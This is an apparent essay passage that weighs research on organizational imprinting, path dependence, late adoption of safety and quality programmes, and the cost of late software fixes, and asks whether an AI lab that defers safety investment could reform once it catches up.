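A bigger bonus did not work better. Of the stuck firms, 8 of the 14 that got one of the two smaller increases recovered completely, compared with 7 of the 24 that got the largest. The journal version, Brandts and Cooper (2006), also reports that large increases had no more impact than small ones. The researchers think the bonus worked mainly as a signal for everyone to try again at the same moment. Firms tended to do better when several employees raised their effort sharply at once. At a lab, announcing that it had caught up could perhaps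 serve as that signal, but only if staff believed their colleagues would act on it.

The gains partly survived cuts to the bonus. After ten rounds with a bonus of 14 points, Brandts and Cooper cut it to 10 in nine firms and back to the original 6 in ten. The cut to 10 did not visibly lower effort. After the cut to 6, average minimum effort fell sharply but stayed above its starting level. Eight of those ten firms had minimum effort above zero before the cut. Of these, two stayed at full effort, two dipped and recovered, and four settled at a lower level. In the two that recovered, some employees kept working hard after the cut until their colleagues raised their effort again.

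Other experiments on temporary incentives give less reason for optimism. Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, tried flat rewards and penalties on groups stuck at poor coordination. Both improved coordination while they lasted, but the groups tended to slip back afterwards. Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011), in *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, subsidized two players out of six. High coordination outlived the subsidy in most groups when payoffs involved chance, but declined when payoffs were certain. Whether the gains last seems to depend on details of the incentive and the game, so it would be rash to assume that a lab's new safety practices would survive once management stopped pushing them.

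Brandts and Cooper also tested the effect of waiting by raising the bonus to 14 in ten firms after 20 rounds at the low rate instead of 10. The recovery was somewhat weaker, though the difference showed up only in the more sensitive of their statistical tests. Employees in these firms responded to the new bonus at first, but those who had raised their effort were quicker to give up when others didn't follow. This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to testing deferral, and the harm from the delay was modest.

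### From short games to companies

Late reform is easier in the weak-link game in one respect, because everybody in the group is better off once effort is high. At a real lab, a product manager whose launch slips because of a safety test may lose out. The game also has no outside competitor to take advantage while the group is raising its effort. The race run by Fernández Domingos and Han has a competitor, but each "company" is one person who can change course with a click.

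Ten rounds of low effort also create a very mild bad habit, without the years of hiring, promotions and software that could entrench one at a company.

But companies can also change in ways the students couldn't. The employees in that experiment couldn't talk to each other, and nobody could give them orders, replace them or explain what the bonus was for. In *Are Experienced Managers Experts at Overcoming Coordination Failure?*, Cooper let volunteers act as managers who could send messages to the employees. Executive MBA students rescued their firms significantly faster than undergraduates did, mainly because they were more likely to use the kind of messages that worked for both groups. According to Cooper, each executive had at least ten years of work experience, including five or more as a supervisor. Experiments in which managers can't speak may therefore understate what determined managers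 could achieve.

Short games are good at isolating a cause. Brandts and Cooper gave some firms a higher bonus and made no change for others, so they could tell that the change in incentives started the recovery and that a fresh start alone did not. The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over outside the game. We can infer very little about the odds for an AI lab from the 15 of 38 stuck firms that recovered completely.

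## Long-term studies of how founding choices shape companies

In experiments, a group can pick up a bad habit in ten rounds, but a company takes years to hire, promote and organize itself around one. Researchers have followed companies over time to see how much of the founders' design survives and what happens to firms that change it. Most of this work is about employment and management, so it applies to safety only by analogy.

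### Imprinting

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations of a given kind tend to appear in bursts and then keep features of the period in which they appeared. For example, industries that predated the factory still used more unpaid family labor in the mid-twentieth century than industries that came later. Stinchcombe thought an old form might last because it still worked well, because people had come to value it for its own sake, or because it faced little competition, so a practice's survival doesn't show that it works well.

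In *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined the idea in three parts. An organization goes through a short period in which it is unusually open to influence, takes on features that reflect its surroundings at the time, and keeps them after the surroundings change. A lab might meet this definition if it still treats safety staff as a luxury after it has become rich, but not if it hires none while it is poor and plenty once it is rich.

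Marquis and Tilcsik also argued that founding is not the only sensitive period. Later transitions can open an organization to influence again, and may add a new imprint without erasing the old one. A defender of deferral could argue that reaching capability parity is such a transition, because the lab's reputation, customers and regulators may all change at about the same time. But an organization takes on the features of its surroundings, and a lab at parity may be in a close race with rivals, so a second sensitive period could make it more reckless.

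### Founders' models in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested whether founding choices last. Its researchers first visited most of the firms in 1994 and 1995. All were Silicon Valley technology companies with at least ten employees, and few were more than ten years old. The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organizational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. They coded the answers by what was meant to keep employees at the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work. The coding allowed 36 combinations, but many of the answers fell into five of them.

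| Model | What keeps employees | How the firm chooses them | How it controls their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Fit with the culture | Peers and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
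| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight |

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) explain that two researchers coded the interviews separately and then compared results. When an answer was unclear, they usually coded it as the engineering model, which was the local norm, so some "engineering" firms may not have had much of a model.

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compares the models described by the founder and the chief executive at 156 firms. Most firms kept the founder's type of model, but at 40 percent the chief executive's was of a different type, and at 48 percent the two differed on at least one of the three dimensions. Of the five models, firms most often changed to bureaucracy, which 8 founders and 26 chief executives described.

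Baron and colleagues also found that the founder's model strongly predicted how heavily a firm was staffed with managers and administrators years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. A chief executive who takes up safety once the lab has caught up could similarly find that its staffing still follows the original plan.

### What change cost

Baron and colleagues had turnover data for 101 firms, which lost an average of 13 percent of their employees a year. Their simplest regression, which covers 93 of the firms, implies annual turnover of about 7 percent where the model had not changed, 11 percent where it had changed on one dimension, 15 percent for two and 21 percent for all three. Baron and colleagues report a gap of only 3.92 points between no change and complete change, but the regression predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared only the added amount.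 Squaring each full prediction before subtracting gives a gap of about 14 points.

The link between changed models and turnover held when the researchers controlled for size, age, industry and a new chief executive. Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff who had been at the firm for at least five years was 4.6 percentage points lower, even after adjusting for recent turnover. Among 54 firms with the necessary data, those with higher turnover also tended to have slower revenue growth. At an AI lab, losing long-serving staff might make new safety practices easier to adopt, since these employees did well without them. But they are also likely to understand the lab's systems best.

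Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001. By then 28 had failed, meaning they had closed, vanished or been sold in poor condition. The researchers also tracked the market value of 42 firms that went public.

| What had changed | Risk of failure, compared with no change | Monthly growth in market value, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment model only | 3.3 times | 5% lower |
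| Outside chief executive only | 0.9 times (not significant) | 1% lower (not significant) |
| Both | 3.1 times | 3% lower |

A gap of 5 percent a month would, after three years, make a firm that had kept its model worth almost six times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed it. That figure comes from a small group of firms during the internet boom and crash, and I don't expect it to hold elsewhere.

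The estimate for failure is also imprecise. The statistics that Hannan and colleagues report imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 times the risk. For an outside chief executive alone, the interval runs from about a sixth of the risk to nearly five times, because only 18 firms made that change and kept their model. The researchers' conclusion that changing the model is more dangerous than changing the leader is therefore less certain than it appears.

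### Whether the change or its timing did the damage

We can't learn from the Stanford study whether changing late is worse, because the researchers knew the founder's model and the model at the time of the interview, but not when the firm switched. A firm that changed in its first year counts the same as one that changed in its ninth.

The results still matter for deferral, because a lab that defers safety is planning to change its organizational model later, while a lab that builds safety in from the start has less to change. If the Stanford findings carry over, a lab that keeps its commitment to invest in safety after catching up could lose experienced staff and even endanger the company, which would give its leaders a reason to settle for decoupling instead. The findings don't show that late change is impossible. The chief executives at 62 of the 156 firms described a different type of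 model from the founder's, and those firms were still operating when the researchers arrived. However, the sample leaves out any firms that tried to change earlier and did not survive.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the change itself caused. Rigoglioso (2007), describing the research for Stanford's business school, reports that firms sometimes tightened controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Such a firm might then fail because of its money problems rather than the change in its model.

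The researchers checked whether a changed model was merely a symptom of a weak company. Baron and colleagues found that changed models still predicted turnover after accounting for layoffs, financial or legal turmoil and executive departures. Hannan and colleagues argue that investors should have noticed any such weakness when the company went public. But a changed model had little or no relationship with a firm's value on its first day of trading, only with how that value grew afterwards. These checks are sensible, but they can't rule out a problem that neither the researchers nor investors could see. Baron and colleagues call their findings on changing models "suggestive, not definitive".

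The firms that moved towards formal procedures most resemble a lab that adopts safety practices late, since written tests and required approvals are also formal procedures. Sixteen firms in the turnover data had moved to bureaucracy from the engineering model or from no clear model. They lost significantly more staff than firms that had always been bureaucratic, but the data seem to include only three always-bureaucratic firms. They also lost more staff than all the firms that had kept their models, but that difference was smaller and not significant at the 5 percent level.

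Formal procedures can work when they come early, as they did at one of the firms that had always been bureaucratic. Its founder wrote an employee handbook and introduced written performance reviews in the first year, and set up controls suited to a much larger company. The firm had low turnover. Baron and colleagues speculate that founders like this one expected growth and hired people who were prepared for it. An AI lab might likewise find it easier to hire engineers who accept that a safety test can delay a launch than to persuade engineers who joined before tests could do so.

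Growing companies may have to change models anyway. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), Antonio Davila, George Foster and Ning Jia studied 78 California companies and concluded that managers who neglect management systems during rapid early growth make that growth less likely to last. Neither finding is about safety, but both suggest that a lab can't avoid the burden of formal procedures by putting them off.

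### How a path forms

Unlike imprinting, path dependence can produce a rigid pattern that nobody intended. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, describe how this happens in three phases:

1. **Preformation.** The organization has many options, although its history and culture already limit them. One decision, perhaps a minor one, sets off a process that reinforces itself.
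2. **Formation.** Each repetition makes the same course more attractive and the alternatives harder to take up.
3. **Lock-in.** The organization keeps to the pattern even when a better one is available. People can still vary how they carry it out, so lock-in is a matter of degree.

Four kinds of self-reinforcement can drive path dependence. A shared rule becomes more useful as more people follow it, and some activities are worth more in combination than separately. People get faster at what they practice. They also tend to back whatever they expect others to back. A large investment alone doesn't create path dependence, because the organization can still write it off and do something else.

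In a later article, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch stress that the theory applies only to some organizations and that a path usually helps an organization at first. It becomes harmful when circumstances change and the organization can't change with them. Their examples are Polaroid and Kodak, which failed to adapt to digital photography. Similarly, a lab that defers safety could form habits of speed that help it while it is behind but become dangerous as its models reach the frontier.

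Sydow and colleagues acknowledge that the economists Liebowitz and Margolis consider path dependence marginal, and that Garud and Karnøe object that the theory leaves too little room for people who set out to change course.

### What could lock in at an AI lab

Sydow and colleagues wrote about organizations in general, so applying their theory to AI labs is an inference. The theory suggests that some parts of a lab would be much harder to change than others.

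Hiring and promotion patterns could reinforce themselves, because ambitious newcomers will choose whatever work gets people promoted. Suppose a lab with 800 employees, 16 of them in safety, decides to hire 400 more people and wants a tenth of its enlarged staff to work on safety. It would need 104 of the new hires, about a quarter, to be safety staff. A rich lab could probably manage that within a year or two. But all 104 would be newcomers, and almost everyone with the seniority to delay a launch would have risen through other work. The safety team would therefore reach its target size long before it gained much authority.

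Bonuses seem easier to fix, since management can rewrite a bonus scheme in a week, and a higher bonus helped some of the stuck groups recover in Brandts and Cooper's experiment. Launch dates are harder to change because so many teams plan around them. A new safety bonus would do little if managers still lost more by missing the date.

Tools and training pipelines (the software that turns data into a finished model) could become hard to change as engineers get practiced at using them and other tools come to depend on them. For example, a lab might never record which data went into which version of a model. Its engineers would become very quick at working this way, and other teams would build tools that assume no such records exist. If a safety team later needed to trace a dangerous behavior to its source, the lab would have to change all of those tools, and it still wouldn't have the missing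 records. But labs replace their models often, so they have more chances to rebuild than a company with one long-lived product.

Unlike markets, organizations have managers who can order people to break a path. But Sydow and colleagues think orders alone will often fail, because managers never fully control the informal side of an organization. The remedies they propose depend on what keeps the path going. People will abandon a shared rule more readily if they are sure everyone else will too, so a lab might do better to change every team's release process on the same day. If the obstacle is a lack of skill, the new method may need a subsidy until people are as good at it as they were at the old one. A lab at parity would then have to accept slower releases for a while, just when its rivals are closest.

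The lab must also see a reason to change. Sydow and colleagues point out that whether a path is inefficient depends on whose interests are measured. If outsiders bear most of the harm, a lab's way of working may look efficient to its managers and shareholders.

### New leaders, acquisitions and fast hiring

The Stanford data suggest that hiring an outside chief executive often goes with a change in a company's culture. Of the 60 firms that had hired one, 42 had also changed the founder's model and 18 had kept it. Among the other 96 firms, only 33 had changed it. We can't tell from this whether the new leaders brought the change or whether boards hired them because change was already under way.

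Among firms that changed by the same amount, Baron and colleagues found slightly lower turnover in those that had already replaced their first chief executive, though the difference was not quite significant. They suggest that staff resent change more when it comes from a founder breaking earlier promises than from a newcomer who never made them. But replacing the chief executive made almost no difference to the risk of failure.

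A founding imprint can also persist while its meaning changes. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture from the inside after its founders had left early. Employees carried the founders' imprint forward, while new leadership and outside pressures helped change its function and how it was expressed over time.

This case counts against the view that a company's first years settle its character. A lab that caught up by working fast could perhaps use that habit to find and fix dangerous flaws quickly. But this is a single case, and it involves a social venture, whose founders presumably left a sense of purpose that later leaders could build on. A lab that has deferred safety would have to create much of that purpose itself. The employees' role is also a warning, because staff who preserve a good imprint against new management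 could preserve a bad one in the same way.

A lab might try to gain a safety culture by acquiring a smaller company that already has one. Using US Census data on workers, Kim (2020) found that employees who joined a firm through the acquisition of a high-tech start-up were more likely to leave than regular hires. Kim argues that most of them had no say in the deal, so more of them ended up at a firm that didn't suit them. Firms that made several acquisitions seemed to get better at keeping people. A lab that made its first acquisition after catching up would lack that experience, and safety researchers who had chosen a small, cautious company might be especially unhappy at a large one that had just finished racing.

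Fast hiring could weaken a lab's good habits or its bad ones. In Weber's experiment, groups that started large could not keep up the high effort that some slowly grown groups maintained, so a lab that expands quickly may weaken its good habits. But Sydow and colleagues note that a path can dissolve when an organization fails to fully socialize its new members. If a lab's old habits are the problem, hiring people faster than it can teach them those habits might help, provided that someone teaches them better ones.

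## Statistical studies of companies that adopt safety and quality programmes late

The Stanford researchers studied the whole design of a firm. Other researchers have tracked a single practice, such as hiring on merit or running a quality programme, across hundreds or thousands of organizations. Their studies are better suited to showing whether adopting a practice late changes anything, and a few deal directly with safety.

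### Why organizations adopt policies they may not follow

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, rules and job titles because courts, investors and the public expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organization look responsible, which helps it raise money and survive. Safety departments are one of their examples. A company needs safety rules to avoid charges of negligence, and a No Smoking sign helps with that even if nobody enforces it.

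When the rules get in the way of the work, the organization loses support if it drops them and efficiency if it follows them. So it keeps the rules but doesn't make the work conform to them. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures that would show whether the rules are working. According to Meyer and Rowan, boards, accreditors and government agencies tend to go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is more comfortable than inspecting.

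All this is easier when outsiders can't judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which customers and governments can inspect, with a high school graduate, whom nobody can easily declare defective. An AI lab produces both kinds of product. Customers can tell within a day whether a model writes good code, but nobody can readily measure the disasters a safety team has prevented. If the theory is right, a lab's safety work is more likely than its capability work to diverge from what the lab has announced.

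Meyer and Rowan also discuss organizations that admit their present arrangements don't work and promise reform. A lab's commitment to invest in safety once it has caught up is a promise of this kind. They considered such promises only a partial solution, because an organization that promises a proper structure later concedes that its current one is illegitimate. A lab that openly defers safety would therefore be in an awkward position, and might publish a safety framework before it was ready to follow one.

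Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall, and they thought that public displays of good faith could commit employees to making things work behind the scenes. They supported their theory with examples rather than measurements, so others had to test it.

### Early and late adopters

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how civil service rules, which replaced political patronage with hiring on merit, spread among 167 American cities between 1880 and 1935. Until about 1915, cities with more of the problems the rules were meant to solve adopted them sooner, and features such as a city's size and share of immigrants helped predict adoption. After that, the same features no longer predicted it. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the later cities adopted the rules because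 civil service had become the accepted way to run a city. Where state law required the rules, they spread quickly.

Tolbert and Zucker inferred the cities' motives from when they adopted reform. They didn't measure whether late adopters hired on merit, although the study is often cited as evidence that late adopters reform in name only. Need could also have become a weaker predictor of adoption without any change in motives. Cities that badly needed reform and had few opponents of it would have adopted it early. The needy cities still without it in 1915 would then mostly be places where something else, such as a powerful political machine, had blocked it.

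A later civil service study, Anirudh Ruhil's *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* (2003), covers 252 cities between 1900 and 1940. It finds that city size and the share of foreign-born residents, along with election rules and state law, were among the factors that largely determined when and where merit systems appeared. This doesn't quite contradict Tolbert and Zucker, because a strong effect before 1915 could show up in an average over all four decades. But *Variations in practice adoption* (Gondo and Amis, 2013) points out that studies of other practices, by Kraatz and Zajac and by Sherer and Lee, also found little evidence that differing motives explain who adopts early and who adopts late.

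Civil service also seems to have changed how cities spent their money. In *Bureaucracy, Infrastructure, and Economic Growth*, James Rauch reasoned that professional officials could wait longer than political appointees for a project's benefits. He found that cities spent a larger share of their budgets on roads and sewers after adopting civil service, controlling for differences between cities and between years. This is an average effect, so late adopters may have changed less than early ones. In *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform*, Nicholas Kuipers and Alexander Sahn found that reform did not reduce foreign-born whites' share of city jobs, and that Irish immigrants in particular made substantial gains, although both critics and admirers often describe reform as a blow to immigrants who owed their jobs to political machines.

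The best evidence that late adopters differ from early ones comes from hospitals, because it covers how organizations used a practice as well as when they adopted it. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) studied total quality management, a set of methods for involving everyone in an organization in finding and removing the causes of poor quality. They used a survey of more than 2,700 American hospitals and archival data on efficiency and legitimacy. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take up the standard version and gained legitimacy instead.

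A lab that turns to safety after catching up will find its rivals' safety frameworks already published. It could copy one in a week and satisfy many of the people who had been asking for one, even if the tests and thresholds suited another lab's models and release process rather than its own. The hospital study suggests that copying for convenience has drawbacks.

However, copying may be less harmful in safety than in quality management. A hospital that tailors a quality programme has an interest in making it work better, but a lab tailoring a safety framework also has a reason to leave out whatever would delay its launches. For a lab in a hurry, a good standard framework copied whole could well be safer than one it wrote itself.

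Quality programmes can also fade after companies adopt them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice* describes many companies whose programmes produced some improvements and then fell apart. People disagreed about goals, senior managers turned to other priorities, and employees came to doubt the company's commitment. An AI lab's safety programme could fade in the same way after the lab's next big launch.

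### Late for the industry and late for the organization

All these studies define "late" by comparison with other organizations, whereas deferral concerns lateness in an organization's own life. An organization can be late in one sense and early in the other. Boston was about 250 years old when Massachusetts introduced civil service rules in 1884, yet it counts as an early adopter. A hospital that opened in 1990 with a standard quality programme would be late for its industry but would have had the programme from its first day.

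The article in MIT Sloan Management Review lists Xerox, Motorola, Ford, Harley-Davidson and Hewlett-Packard among the companies that committed fully to quality management, changed how they managed and improved their products. All five were long established. Ford, for example, was founded in 1903 and took up the new methods in the early 1980s. Because these are success stories, they don't show how often old companies succeed, but they do show that large manufacturers with decades-old habits could make a major change in how they worked.

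If some labs invest in safety early and another waits until it has caught up, the one that waits starts later than its rivals and has years of habits to change. The findings on late adopters are then relevant to what it might copy and why. If every lab waits, they would all have years of habits to change, but none would be late compared with its rivals, so the hospital study doesn't apply to them.

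### A chemical industry promise without penalties

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. By the end of the 1980s, the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had launched a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members, many of them decades old, had to sign up to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents.

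Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members then reduced their toxic releases faster than other chemical companies. They used mandatory reports to the government from more than 3,000 American plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

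Members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. Reported toxic releases were falling across American industry in those years, so a member could truthfully say that its emissions had fallen since it joined. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme was probably not the reason. It is hard to judge whether a lab has kept a catch-up commitment for the same reason, since safety spending may be rising at every lab.

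King and Lenox blame the absence of explicit penalties. The public tends to judge chemical companies together, so every member benefits when the industry looks more responsible, even one that does nothing. A company with a poor record also has the most to gain from joining, since membership makes it look like the others. Unless the association can expose or expel companies that fall short, those companies get the benefit without improving. The association didn't require outside certification during the years studied, whereas American nuclear operators inspected each other's plants.

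The programme may have done better on accidents. Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) followed plants until 2001. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent, but *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimates that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. The accident estimate depends on statistical assumptions about why companies joined, so its size is uncertain.

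One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a lab's late promises might be fairly reliable on security, because a theft of model weights would hurt the lab itself, but much less reliable on harms to the public.

### Which promises companies keep

Some companies do keep their promises. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, investigated when they do so. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that accepts this offer is in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel studied industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether those that had made this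 promise went on to comply better.

Companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had promised without an explicit threat of penalties. Short and Toffel argue that a company that volunteers has its own motives for complying, which regular inspections can reinforce. A company that promises only to escape an immediate threat may have no such motives, and can lose interest once the threat is gone.

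This suggests that an AI lab's promise to invest in safety once it catches up would be more believable if the lab made it freely, in an industry that regulators inspect regularly, than if it made it the week after a scandal to head off a new law. A lab that has caught up will also find it much easier to keep an expensive promise if inspectors visit its rivals too.

Short and Toffel also found that companies with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Of these studies, this finding comes closest to showing whether neglect makes later reform harder, and it is discouraging. But the poor record may not cause the broken promises, since managers who have never cared about pollution would produce both. A lab that held back on safety because it sincerely thought its models were too weak to matter might behave differently, though outsiders would find it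 hard to tell such a lab from one that didn't care.

### What random inspections changed

Companies that choose to adopt a safety practice differ from those that don't, which makes most comparisons between them hard to interpret. California's workplace safety regulator happened to avoid this problem by picking some workplaces to inspect at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces, all in dangerous industries, with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't.

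| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 9.4% lower | about 2% to 16% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | about 8% to 40% lower |

If both central estimates are right, the average cost per injury also fell. A workplace that would otherwise have had 100 injuries costing $1 million would have had about 91 costing $740,000, or about $8,200 each instead of $10,000. Inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries more effectively than minor ones, although the wide intervals make this uncertain.

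Levine, Toffel and Johnson found that inspections had no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or business survival. The Stanford firms, by contrast, were more likely to fail if they had changed their employment model. An inspector typically asks for something narrower, such as a machine guard or better training, which a company can provide without rethinking what sort of company it is. A lab that had put off safety might likewise be able to add access controls or a required test at modest cost, but have far more trouble giving a safety team the power to stop a launch.

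The inspected workplaces already had established routines and staff, and they still became safer. That is fairly strong evidence that habit alone doesn't prevent late improvement. But outside inspectors with legal powers caused the improvement, and the study doesn't show that workplaces would have made the same changes just to keep an earlier promise. It also didn't compare workplaces that had neglected safety for a long time with those that hadn't.

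### How a hollow policy can become real

Researchers who visit an organization only once can mistake a delay in following a policy for permanent decoupling, where the policy is adopted but never followed. András Tilcsik avoided this in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) by studying one government agency in a post-communist country over time. The agency adopted formal rules for allocating money but kept allocating it informally. It hired people with the right training to maintain the rules for show, but these newcomers believed in them. As they became more numerous and influential and the older officials left, the agency began to follow the rules.

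Something similar could happen at an AI lab. To make its safety framework look credible, a lab would have to recruit respected safety researchers, who would probably not be content to write documents that nobody used. Some would rise to positions where they could insist that the lab follow the framework. If Meyer and Rowan are right about good faith, even some existing employees might come to believe in the policy after defending it often enough.

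One obvious weakness of the comparison is that an agency official in a poor job market may have little choice but to stay and wait for the old guard to retire, while a safety researcher whose lab ignores its own framework can usually find a better job within weeks. If the most committed researchers keep leaving, the remaining staff may be less committed to safety. The example is also a single agency, chosen because it was interesting, so it shows that a policy existing only on paper can later be put into practice, but not how often this happens.

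Gondo and Amis argue that even people who sincerely believe in a practice can fail to carry it out, because they never notice which of their habits conflict with it. In their theory, accepting a practice is separate from thinking consciously about how to carry it out.

| | People accept the practice | People doubt the practice |
|---|---|---|
| They think hard about carrying it out | They change the organization to fit it | They change the practice to suit themselves |
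| They carry it out without much thought | Unintentional decoupling | Intentional decoupling |

Gondo and Amis cite research by Amy Edmondson and colleagues on 16 hospitals that introduced a new technology for heart surgery. Surgical teams needed to communicate differently to use it properly. The less successful hospitals kept the old operating-room hierarchy without ever deciding to, because they didn't see that it was a problem.

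A lab's leaders could make the same mistake after catching up. They might sincerely accept that safety now matters and hire a good team, but still hold launch meetings where the product manager presents a date and everyone else explains how they will meet it. The people in those meetings wouldn't think they were ignoring the safety team.

Gondo and Amis add that popular practices are especially prone to this. The language that makes a practice sound obviously right also discourages people from asking what it requires of them. Nobody at a lab will argue against "responsible development", so nobody may have to say which launches it should delay. The theory is plausible, but Gondo and Amis did not test it, and the hospital example supports only part of it.

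### From workplaces to AI labs

The hazards in these studies were mostly familiar. California's inspectors had detailed rules and long experience of what injures people, and a manager who received a list of violations usually knew how to fix them. An AI lab that starts late may have to do research before it knows what to fix. Inspectors could still check simpler things at a lab, such as who has access to the weights and whether a required test took place.

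Injuries are also common enough to study statistically. Even so, Levine, Toffel and Johnson needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9 percent fall in the injury rate, and their confidence interval came close to zero. Only a handful of labs are near the frontier, and the harms that most worry safety researchers have not happened or are very rare. Even if late investment in safety halved the chance of a catastrophe, a comparison of six or seven labs could not detect it. Researchers could learn more from frequent, smaller failures, such as harmful outputs that get past a model's safeguards, but the results may not apply to catastrophes, since Responsible Care had different effects on routine pollution and on accidents.

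Lack of time is probably a greater obstacle than age. The organizations in these studies had years to adjust, and Tilcsik's agency had to wait for much of its staff to turn over. A safety practice that took five years to become established would count as a success in most of this research, but a lab that started only after catching up would release many frontier models in those five years.

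## Engineering studies of adding safety to a finished system

An organization may need years to change its habits, but its product could be easier to change. A lab that put off safety would be in a much better position if its engineers could fix the system cheaply later. Software engineers have studied the cost of late changes since the 1970s, though mostly for ordinary rather than dangerous mistakes.

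### What a late fix costs

In 1976, the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that mistakes in software become more expensive to fix the longer they remain. His 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, drew on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before customers received the software, though it rose less steeply on small ones. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work, so one wrong sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

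Engineers have repeated the claim ever since, but the evidence for it is thin. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation back to Boehm's book or related works. It found only nine sources with data from real projects, and in most cases nobody can now check the underlying figures.

They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking software, medical devices and engineering design tools. A typical project had six people and lasted about two months. Developers timed their work in minutes and recorded when each defect arose and when it was removed.

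| When the defect arose | Median fix at the first check | In integration testing | In system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development began | 10 minutes | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases is statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 minutes in the first tests of the code. Fix times varied widely. For requirements defects, the slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes at the first check and at least 126 minutes in system testing. With this much variation, the analysis could easily have missed a doubling, though a hundredfold increase would have been hard to miss.

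These teams had worked on quality from the start, however. They all used a method built around early reviews, developed by the employer of two of the researchers, and they removed 44 percent of their defects before they started coding. The late fixes dealt with the defects that remained. The study therefore suggests that late fixes can take little work for a team that has been looking for problems all along, which a lab that deferred safety has not done. The data also end at delivery and don't account for how serious each defect was.

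Menzies and colleagues think that bad early decisions about a system's architecture may still be too expensive to reverse. They mention a million-line missile defense system on which late changes stayed fairly cheap, which Boehm attributed to the engineers' early work on architectural risks. At an AI lab, adding a missing password check is a small fix at any time, but rebuilding a training pipeline that never recorded where its data came from is closer to changing the architecture.

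### How Android became safer without a full rewrite

Google's Android operating system is a better test of adding safety late, because Google set out to remove a whole class of dangerous flaws from a mature product. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Google began to prioritize safer languages for new code in 2019, when Android was more than a decade old. One of these languages is Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors before the program can run.

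Google made the safer languages work alongside the old C++ and left most existing code in place. Memory flaws still fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In *Rust in Android*, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20 percent, the lowest yet. His chart shows the share above the industry's usual 70 percent from 2019 to 2021 and below it every year since.

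The number of memory flaws fell too, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android had about 290 vulnerabilities in total in 2019 and roughly 200 in 2024, so the number of other flaws rose from about 70 to about 150. People may simply have looked harder for them, but a safer language evidently did not make Android safer in every respect.

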